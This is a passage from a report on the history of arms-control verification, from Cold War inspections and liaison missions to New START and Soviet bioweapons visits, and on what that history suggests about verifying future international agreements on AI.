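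In their model, B can pay a cost *k* for a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, the new weapon becomes obvious. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which plays much the same part as *d* did above. Let *G* be B's gain from having the weapon, and let *S* be the value that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which A can offer B as a reward for restraint. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B will keep to the deal if

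[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. If *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 40, A needs at least a 22% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is worth twice as much, so that *G* is 80, the required chance about triples, to 67%.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Sometimes A can meet it with its own spies and satellites. The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s and 1930s without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. When A can't meet the requirement on its own, B has to let A's people in. Some level of access will always satisfy A, since unlimited access would make detection certain. If access did B no harm, the two states could therefore always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon was.

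Access harms B when it reveals more than whether B is complying. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. With that knowledge, A might do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal, and it cannot credibly promise to do neither. Openness is therefore safe for B only up to a maximum level, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. A deal is possible only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum openness that satisfies A. If B could safely allow a detection chance of up to 50%, the two states in the example could agree when the weapon was worth 40 but not when it was worth 80.

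A host may most want to hide its weaknesses. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would reveal how small its stockpiles were. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If inspections had revealed the shortage, France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. A government that is behind in AI, or whose military systems work badly, could have the same reason to keep an observer out.

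In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the negotiations that later produced the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen secret technology in American factories. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections in 1987. By then, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

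This change is awkward for the theory. It fits the prediction that states will agree once the trade-off looks mild, but the Soviet military's secrets had not become much less sensitive between 1983 and 1987. The inspection procedures had changed, and so had the leadership's view of the secrets, while Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking broadly better relations with the West. Coe and Vaynman reasonably rely on what policymakers believed about the risks, but this makes it hard to judge how severe a trade-off is before negotiations have succeeded or failed. The three rivalries they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, which indicates how much was at stake but doesn't measure how much arming the trade-off caused.

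Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the problem: better sensors that work from outside the country, more open societies, and a neutral third party that reports only whether a state has complied. The third party would have to keep what it learned secret, which may be difficult, since the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. A state can also open its less sensitive sites and keep the others closed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that leaving out the bases was not necessarily a failure, because Iran might have rejected a deal that covered them and partial monitoring could still have deterred cheating.

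### Missiles and biology

Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions of dual use, distinguishability and integration, help explain which technologies face the worst trade-off. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, low distinguishability raises the minimum access that the observing state needs, and high integration lowers the maximum that the host can safely give. Vaynman and Volpe compared twenty-four military technologies and found that agreements varied roughly as this reasoning suggests.

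| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | High | Low | Limits that each side could check largely from a distance |
| Production of nuclear material | Low | Low | Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities |
| Warships | High | High | Limits checked through each side's own intelligence |
| Modern biotechnology | Low | High | A ban without effective verification |

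At one extreme, a satellite can count missile silos without revealing anything about the rest of the economy. At the other, an inspector who walks through a biological plant may see valuable industrial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Daley adds that technology was not the only obstacle in biology, since talks on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention also broke down over commercial confidentiality, export controls and research on biological defence.

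The military and civilian uses of a technology can also become more separate over time. In 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of facility as part of a proposed missile freeze, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement mostly to this separation, whereas Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. If better satellites made the agreement possible, governments concerned about military AI should invest in better monitoring, but if separation did, they could instead try to keep military AI on its own hardware and at its own sites.

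Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to resemble biotechnology, but AI was not among their twenty-four cases. They left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, so their forecast for AI is an extrapolation.

### Three inspections or seven

Even if both sides agree on what to inspect, they have to decide how much inspection is enough. In the test-ban negotiations of the early 1960s, for example, the argument was ultimately about how many inspections to allow.

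The American figure began as a sampling rule. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) described the reasoning he had given the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, a few months earlier. Soviet scientists thought their country had at most 60 seismic events a year that distant instruments could not identify, while American scientists thought there were many more. The United States wanted to inspect one in five, which meant 12 inspections if the Soviet scientists were right and up to 20 if the Americans were. Better instruments had since reduced the number of doubtful events, so Dean said eight to ten might be enough.

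Both sides changed their offers over the years. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, against an American figure of 20. In November 1961 it withdrew its offer of inspections, calling them a way to send in "NATO spies". It returned to two or three at the end of 1962, and the United States came down to seven in February 1963. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

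The two governments even disagreed about what they had already said. Kuznetsov claimed that Dean had offered to accept three inspections, and Dean wrote his letter to deny it. Dean had told Kuznetsov that three inspections would amount to one, because the United States would never dare use up its last inspection and would argue at length over whether to use the second.

Suppose that there are 60 doubtful seismic events in a year, that one of them is a secret test and that inspectors choose at random. Three inspections would give a 5% chance of visiting the right place, and seven would give about 12%. If a cheating state needed a series of five tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 23% with three inspections and 47% with seven. Inspectors would do better than this by going to the most suspicious events first. Whether a 23% or 47% chance is enough to deter a government depends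 on how much it values the tests and how much it fears getting caught, which seismology cannot determine.

According to Burr and Montford, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that a test ban treaty carried some risk but thought that having no treaty was more dangerous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, worried much more about undetected Soviet explosions. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a fear much like the British Admiralty's in 1932. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, sums up the deadlock by saying that the United States saw disarmament promises without control as empty, while the Soviet Union saw inspection without disarmament as little different from espionage.

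The political scientist Nancy Gallagher draws a general conclusion from this history in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), which covers test-ban negotiations from the Eisenhower administration to the Clinton administration. As Daley presents her argument, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, critics of the test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave, and each side preferred the assumptions that suited it.

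Technical work is still useful under Gallagher's view. Better seismology allowed the American figure to fall from 20 to eight or ten. But a government that does not want an agreement can always, without saying anything false, ask for more certainty than any inspection system could provide.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that with AI these problems make one another worse. A host that fears espionage restricts what monitors may see, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents on the other side use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which gives the host more reason to fear espionage.

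Better analysis can help an observer learn more from less access, but it can also reveal more from data that looked harmless. Daley suggests that summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a record of outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could learn more by combining such records with data on power consumption, satellite images and job advertisements. The host also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data that the other side has stored.

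Suppose, for example, that A needs a 60% chance of detecting a violation and B will accept losing up to 30 units of sensitive information. With older tools, full access to a site gives A a 60% chance and B loses 25 units, so they can agree. New software raises the detection chance to 80% but also raises the loss to 50 units, so B cuts access to three-fifths. If detection and loss both fall in proportion to access, B loses 30 units but A has only a 48% chance of detection, and the deal fails. If the software had raised the loss to only 35 units, B could have allowed enough access for a detection chance of about 69%, and they could still have agreed.

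Daley's conclusion that a stronger monitor can "narrow the space for agreement" holds only if the monitor's ability to spy improves faster than its ability to check compliance. Nobody knows yet whether AI will have that effect. In a related argument, Vaynman's earlier paper *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) says that technology which improves monitoring from outside a country makes agreements easier, since it reduces the need to let anyone in, while technology that helps states hide things makes them harder. For monitoring that needs the host's consent, she stresses demonstrable control, meaning that the host can limit what a tool collects and confirm that it has kept to the limit.

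Daley builds on this idea by proposing what he calls filterability. A filterable system separates the answer to the compliance question from everything else the monitor might learn, and lets the host check what the monitor has collected, kept and passed on. For example, a chip-monitoring system might confirm that no training run had exceeded an agreed size without disclosing what the chips were doing. Before anyone relied on such a system, technical experts would test how much it leaked when someone questioned it repeatedly or combined its answers with other data. Daley also wants the two sides to run joint tests of possible violations before their negotiating positions harden, so that later demands for access are based on evidence.

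He acknowledges that researchers have measured and reduced leakage only in six narrow verification tasks, not in a complete system under attack by a state. He also notes that filtering the official channel doesn't stop spies and satellites, which can supply context that makes a filtered answer revealing. In some cases, the information that proves compliance is also what the host needs to keep secret.

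Telemetry, the data a missile sends back by radio during a test flight, is a clear Cold War example. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* explains that the same signals helped the United States measure a Soviet missile's payload capacity, which the SALT II treaty limited, and estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. As a compromise, the treaty allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification. It did not clearly define when encryption impeded verification, and by 1984 the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the rule.

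It is especially hard to limit what an embedded observer learns. An engineer can build a sensor that records only one measurement, but a person who spends months at a data centre will notice who works there, how often equipment fails and whether the staff seem worried. Managed access lets the host keep the observer out of certain rooms, but the host cannot check what they remember afterwards. The host also has reason to worry about spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted.

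*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It reviews three types of nuclear agreement and finds that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development on large numbers of specialised chips would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. The preparation would include developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information, and setting up an incomplete monitoring system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted it to. Setting up that system may be harder than it sounds, because a host that expects modest access to expand later will weigh the drawbacks of the expanded access before agreeing to the modest access.

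## Did stationed observers reduce suspicion between East and West?

Between 1946 and 2020, Moscow and the Western powers repeatedly let each other's officers watch their armed forces at close range. Five such arrangements suggest that observers were good at ruling out specific threats, such as a surprise attack from East Germany or a banned missile leaving a factory. There is much less evidence that they changed either side's view of the other's intentions, and governments usually admitted observers when relations were already improving.

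### The liaison missions in divided Germany

The earliest of the five began among allies in late 1944, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed that the commander of each occupation zone in Germany would receive liaison officers from the other zones. Britain and the Soviet Union settled the details in September 1946, and the Americans and the French made their own agreements with the Soviets in April 1947. According to an article in the CIA's files, the American agreement promised identical passes and "complete freedom of travel wherever and whenever it will be desired", without an escort, except to places that housed military units. Soviet officers had the same rights in the western zones.

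As the Cold War set in, the officers turned to collecting intelligence. The museum curator Bernd von Kostka, in *Licence to Spy*, puts the combined strength of the three western missions at only 63. Fourteen of these were American, according to DVIDS's *Huebner-Malinin Agreement creates Military Liaison Missions*, a US military account. The missions divided East Germany into three areas and swapped them every few weeks. Two teams toured each area, one watching ground forces and the other air forces. They recorded units' locations, strength and new equipment. In some years they took more than 500,000 photographs.

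Permanent restricted areas covered about a quarter of East Germany, and temporary ones brought the total to as much as a third. The teams could reach the rest of the country, but Soviet commanders could put whatever they most wanted to hide in a closed area.

The tours were sometimes dangerous. Thompson's *Getting Clobbered* reports from US Army records that the American mission sent out more than 600 tours a year in the early 1980s, and that about 2% of them ended in a detention or another incident. Soviet and East German drivers sometimes rammed mission cars, and one collision killed Philippe Mariotti of the French mission in 1984. On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. After another shooting injured an American driver in September 1987, the Soviets apologised.

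East Germany was not a party to the agreements and gained nothing from them. It could not stop the tours, but its security service, the Stasi, obstructed them where it could. Even so, Moscow and Washington kept the missions open after Nicholson's death until 1990, just before Germany reunified, so both governments presumably thought the access was worth the friction.

Much of the missions' value to the western powers was early warning. By the end of the 1950s, von Kostka writes, these powers regarded the missions as an outstanding and reliable source of such warning. A Soviet invasion would have required large movements of troops and tanks through a country that the teams toured every day, so the absence of such movements was evidence that no attack was close. The officers could report what the other side was "not up to", in von Kostka's words, and they kept western and Soviet commanders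 in contact during crises.

This reassurance was narrow, and the teams had to renew it with every tour. Von Kostka also relies mainly on the missions' reputation among the governments that used them, and a government can value a warning system without becoming less suspicious of the country it watches.

### Exercises and inspections under the Stockholm and Vienna Documents

The Stockholm Document of 1986 addressed a similar fear, that an army might prepare an attack under cover of an exercise. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states had promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, but in the Soviet Union this applied only within 250 kilometres of its European borders. According to a U.S. Department of State summary, the Stockholm rules applied as far east as the Urals and required 42 days' notice of most exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. States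 also had to announce activities with more than 40,000 troops a year ahead, and those with more than 75,000 two years ahead. Massing 80,000 troops without that notice would therefore break the rules, whatever the troops were for.

The host could not refuse an inspection within the annual quota. The Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

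The first American inspection took place near Minsk in 1987. The Soviet Union had announced an exercise with 15,000 troops, enough to require notice but too few to require observers. American intelligence saw that parts of two divisions were taking part and suspected the true number was higher. The United States sent a request to inspect through its military attaché's office in Moscow, and the Soviets agreed almost immediately. The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) describes how four American officers spent two days covering about 20 square miles in jeeps and helicopters that the Soviets provided. They did not enter any headquarters or command post but saw enough to conclude that the exercise was no larger than announced. The Soviet Union later inspected an exercise in Turkey.

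Conditions near Minsk were close to ideal for an observer, because 15,000 troops in the field are hard to hide from a helicopter and the Americans had a specific doubt and a declared number to check.

NATO learned little from more routine visits. Between April and October 1987, about 30 of its officers watched nine Warsaw Pact exercises, while about 40 Warsaw Pact officers watched eight of NATO's. A West German officer told the newspaper that the aim had not really been to gain new information. He was reassured less by anything the observers saw than by the Soviets carrying out the agreement "with no hitches and no arguments or difficulties". But the Soviets did only what the rules required. They pointed out their command posts but kept visitors outside, whereas NATO invited Warsaw Pact officers into its own for map briefings.

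Talks that opened in Vienna in 1989 led to a successor, the Vienna Document, which was last updated in 2011 and now has 57 participating states. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) oversees it. States exchange data every year on their forces, defence plans and military budgets, and host visits to check the data.

These measures did not stop a member that had decided to use force. When Russia first invaded Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine invited OSCE personnel to look into military activity on its territory, but they could not get into Crimea. In 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border, Russia refused to explain what they were doing, though it accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. Rosa Hernández adds in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) that Russia stopped hosting visits early in 2022, citing COVID-19, shortly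 before its full-scale invasion.

An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) concedes that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but suggests that they can provide early warning when a state departs from the behaviour they lead others to expect. Russia's halt to visits was such a departure, but it was a weak signal by itself because a state with peaceful intentions might also have turned visitors away during a pandemic.

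European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that Russia announced on 16 January 2023 that it would not supply its annual data either. Russia complained that the Czech Republic had stopped applying the document to it and that Ukraine had refused to take part in the exchange, and it assumed that both would obtain any data it supplied. A Russian diplomat told TASS that Ukraine's military might use the data. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had already argued in August 2022 that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information". Russia may have had other motives, but this objection is hard to dismiss when one of the recipients is at war with Russia.

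### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty placed observers at factory gates. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans began work at Votkinsk, then a closed city of 100,000 people, and 21 Soviets arrived at Magna, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Votkinsk post was more useful because the plant still assembled the permitted SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, and the Americans had to tell the two apart. Magna had stopped making rocket motors for the banned Pershing II in 1987, and the United States offered it for reciprocity. Gate monitoring was only part of the inspection effort. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by mid-1989 American teams had carried out 245 inspection missions under the treaty and Soviet teams 97.

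At Votkinsk the inspectors worked in pairs, patrolled a perimeter of 4.7 kilometres and took measurements only with Soviet escorts present. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* notes that they wrote up the results each month in two originals, one for each government. This gave the two sides a common record to argue from.

The inspectors led confined lives. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, wrote in a letter that they worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building and lived in an area of about 2.5 acres. Inspectors had to ask a day ahead to leave the area, were often refused, and always had an escort when they went out. Her letter appears in an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

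The worst dispute concerned CargoScan, an X-ray system that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the missile was inside its railcar. The Americans finished installing it in January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials objected to its X-ray safety procedures, its storage of data on magnetic tape and the rules for operating it jointly. When a railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March, the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The railcar stayed in the American compound, under constant watch, for more than a week.

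On 9 March the Soviets moved the railcar out and sent two more railcars past the inspectors without a scan. The Americans inspected those two manually. They also had the first missile's canister opened to look inside, but they were allowed only eight openings a year, too few to replace the scanner.

The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) believed this was the highest-level complaint yet made under the treaty, and thought the administration feared that conservative critics would use the dispute against the arms agreements it hoped to sign that year. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet objections without weakening CargoScan, which was running by the end of March.

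Inspectors had therefore caused a quarrel between foreign ministers, which is a risk of any close monitoring. But the two governments settled it within weeks because both wanted the treaty to work. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about compliance disputes under three arms treaties, including this one. Whether they could be resolved often depended more on politics than on technique, and above all on the parties' commitment to arms control.

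The inspectors often came to trust their counterparts. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, told The Moscow Times (2012) that he still had the greatest respect for the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with. The newspaper also reported lasting friendships and marriages. But these are participants' fond memories, and friendship between officers does not necessarily affect the governments that decide what weapons to build.

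### Russian officers at an American warning centre

In December 1999 a group of Russian officers went to Colorado to watch American warning data, in case of a false alarm that one country had attacked the other. Many people feared that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Experts thought a faulty sensor might report an attack that had not happened, though they did not expect missiles to launch themselves. Russia was especially vulnerable because its warning network had gaps. In 1995 its radar operators had seen a research rocket launched from Norway whose flight looked like that of an American Trident missile.

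The United States and Russia agreed in September 1998 to share data on missile launches, but talks on the details stopped in spring 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. According to Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, concern about the year 2000 helped revive the idea. Eighteen Russian officers worked at the temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. The centre was at Peterson Air Force Base, near but outside the main American warning centre.

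Each crew had three Russian officers, three American officers and two interpreters. For any launch the centre covered, they would learn the time and place of lift-off, the direction of flight, the expected time and place of impact, the type of booster and whether there was one missile or several. They could discuss this with Moscow over a dedicated telephone line. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that Russia supplied no electronic data of its own. Some analysts suspected that Russia did not want to reveal how far its network had decayed.

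The crews detected three Scud missiles that Russian forces had fired at Chechnya, but these flew less than 500 kilometres, below the centre's reporting limit. No major problems occurred at the new year. Both sides found the work congenial, Steinbruner reports, but the centre never had to resolve a real alarm.

The goodwill also did not last long enough to produce a permanent version. Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to set one up in Moscow, but the incoming Bush administration effectively suspended the project in January 2001. Unresolved details, including Russian tax policy, had also delayed it. By June 2001 the building was empty, and local teenagers were reportedly drinking there.

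Steinbruner doubted that the planned centre would have reassured Russia in a confrontation. The United States would have shared processed results without the underlying sensor readings or their margins of error. If Russian radar had then shown something slightly different, Moscow would have struggled to tell an honest discrepancy from deception. He expected the restrictions on shared data to do little harm in quiet times, but thought they could create suspicion in a confrontation. The systems Daley proposes, which filter what a monitor learns about AI, could have the same weakness.

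### New START inspections

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country at most 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors made short visits to bases rather than living beside them. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* reports that each side could make 18 inspections a year.

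The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how inspectors checked warheads. The host first declared how many reentry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads, were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles themselves. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year.

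Suppose that 10% of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared. Ten independent random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 10%. The inspections were therefore much better at deterring widespread false declarations than at catching a small number of them.

The two countries carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to resume them in August 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Avi Kirpekar, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that Moscow said inspections could yield intelligence to help Ukraine attack the inspected bases.

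In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the New START limit, according to the Arms Control Association. After that, each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. But the Deep Cuts Commission warned in *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) that confidence about warheads would decline without notifications and inspections.

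The State Department had high confidence that Russia made no large-scale breach in 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. It acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. The end of inspections therefore seems to have made the United States more doubtful about small violations without convincing it that Russia was cheating on a large scale. Russia also stopped sending data and most notifications, so it is hard to tell how much of this doubt came from the loss of inspections.

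New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. As of December 2026, no negotiations on a successor treaty had begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

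### Did observers build trust, or did trust admit observers?

In most of these cases the political change came first. Negotiators in Stockholm spent eighteen months arguing about what their conference was for. They made faster progress after Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in late 1985, and an agreement became possible only when the Soviet Union signalled in late summer 1986 that it would accept on-site inspection. The INF inspectors arrived during the same period of improving relations. Political crises also disrupted transparency measures. The Kosovo crisis interrupted the talks on missile data, and the war in Ukraine prevented New START inspections from resuming.

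American–Russian relations deteriorated badly during the decade of frequent New START inspections, which suggests that observers were not a powerful cause of trust. Relations might have deteriorated faster without the inspections, but there is no comparable pair of rivals without inspections to test this against.

Successful access seemed to make further access easier. In 1987 governments saw Soviet conduct under the Stockholm rules as important for the talks on nuclear inspections, and negotiators of the later START treaty studied the experience at Votkinsk and Magna. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) finds that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones. Officials may have learned from the early systems that inspections were tolerable. Another possible explanation is that improving relations allowed a weak system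 first and a stronger one later.

Hostility did not always end access. The liaison missions kept operating through four decades of hostility, and New START inspections continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea. But both began when relations were better, and none of the five arrangements began when relations were at their worst. The Year 2000 centre came closest. It opened months after the rupture over Kosovo, to prevent an accident that neither country wanted.

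This history bears on a current disagreement about nuclear arms control. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, argues that a new treaty between the United States and Russia should concentrate on inspections and information sharing, and that formal agreements are useful even amid deep mistrust. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) describes it as implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory soon. The liaison missions support Albertson's view that access can be useful between enemies. They are less helpful as a guide to how enemies could first agree on access, because the Soviet Union had granted it to the Western powers when they were allies.

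### What the observers could count

All five groups watched for physical objects or events, and AI offers only partial equivalents.

| Observers | Relations while they worked | What they could count or measure | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison missions | Mostly hostile | Units, vehicles and their movements | Drones and other AI-equipped hardware in the field |
| Stockholm and Vienna observers and inspectors | Improving at first, hostile from 2014 | Troops and tanks in an exercise | AI-equipped vehicles, but not what their software can do |
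| INF residents | Mostly improving | Missile stages leaving one plant | Chips entering or leaving a data centre, but not models |
| Year 2000 officers | Recovering after Kosovo | Missile launches | Launches of AI-guided missiles, but not cyberattacks |
| New START inspectors | Fairly good at first, then worsening | Warheads on a chosen missile | Chips in a chosen rack |

The liaison officers' method would transfer best to AI that is built into military hardware. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) gives the example of a state that sends drones with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border. Its neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drones are there and whether they signal a change in military posture. An observer could help answer those questions by watching where the drones go and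 what other forces accompany them.

Inspection at a gate is less promising for AI. It worked at Votkinsk because missiles were large and had to leave the plant by rail. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips arriving by lorry, but someone could send a trained model out over a network without passing the gate.

New START's spot checks might suit large clusters of AI chips fairly well. The host would declare the chips in every rack, and an inspector would choose a rack and check it against the declaration. Counting was enough for the treaty's purposes because a nuclear warhead on a missile has only one use, but an inspector who had counted the chips correctly would still need to find out what they had been used for.

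## Have visits settled suspicions of covert weapons programmes?

Inspectors at Votkinsk and at New START bases checked weapons that both sides agreed existed. A suspicion that the host is hiding a whole programme is harder to settle. Foreign teams visited suspect sites in the Soviet Union, North Korea, Iraq and South Africa during the 1990s, with differing results. Some of the suspicions were correct, so the visits are better judged by whether they brought governments' beliefs closer to the truth than by whether they provided reassurance.

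### The Soviet biological programme

By the mid-1980s, the United States and Britain had collected a good deal of intelligence suggesting that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. Their leaders took up the matter only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed research at an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). He writes that the intelligence became credible enough for high-level attention only with Pasechnik's evidence. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited a joint team to visit.

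Pasechnik's institute belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973 as a civilian cover for weapons work. The team asked to see four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well. But the two sides first had to agree on the list of sites, the size of the team, the length of the visits, the rules for recording and the visitors' vaccinations. These talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the buildings and prepare cover stories.

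The visits took place in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines ground salt.

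A mill or an aerosol chamber can have a peaceful use (the problem of low distinguishability described earlier), so the team had to judge the Soviet explanations as well as the equipment. It could check those explanations against what Pasechnik had said. Visitors who knew nothing about the institute might have believed the story about the salt, but the team left more suspicious than it had arrived. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later defected to the United States and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the team.

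Gorbachev's invitation had been unconditional, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet delegation toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the offensive programme that the United States ended in 1969. It saw dilapidated storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons. It also saw working test grids at Dugway in Utah, which the Americans used for defensive research. The Soviet side still claimed that the United States had mothballed its programme rather than ended it. But Alibekov, who was in the delegation, recalled in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the trip convinced him the Americans really had given up biological weapons.

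President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The statement also provided for long-term exchanges of scientists between biological facilities, which would have been the nearest thing to embedded observers. The exchanges never happened, because the three governments soon became preoccupied with arguments about how to visit military sites.

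The new process began badly, with an inquiry Yeltsin had ordered into the Leningrad institute. American and British observers attended in November 1992 and ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, and the observers left frustrated by how superficial the inquiry had been.

American and British teams made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, three to new sites and one back to Obolensk. They had to give only 24 hours' notice, but staff at government plants were clearly ready for them. The two sides disagreed about where a site ended. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors were worried about other organisations on the same grounds. Russia treated these as separate sites because they were legally separate, and would open them only if the visitors gave up other places on their list. The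 teams still found evidence of weapons-related work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling equipment. Some laboratories had much stricter containment than their current work required.

Russian teams made return visits early in 1994. The drug company Pfizer let them into two American sites only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. One of these, at Vigo in Indiana, contained the remains of an anthrax plant from the 1940s. In Liverpool, Evans Medical had little difficulty showing that it had never done prohibited work. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have exposed Pfizer's commercial secrets, but the industry's strong reaction contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification protocol for the convention.

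The process stopped soon afterwards. In October 1994 Russia gave a presentation on its past weapons work that fell well short of what the other two governments expected. Russia never opened its military biological sites, which mattered more than Biopreparat's institutes because Biopreparat was peripheral to the programme. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the process and received no reply.

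Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Western assessments of Soviet violations, though without a "smoking gun", but did not establish whether Russia had ended the programme. In 2002 Western experts were still divided over whether it was active, dormant or beyond revival. Kelly partly blames managed access, the practice of limiting what visitors see, which he says works only if the host is otherwise very cooperative. In Russia, each closed room added to the suspicion. Kelly advised the British government, and readers could not check most of his details because the teams' reports were still classified when he wrote. But Yeltsin's admission and Alibekov's account, both from the Soviet side, support his main claim.

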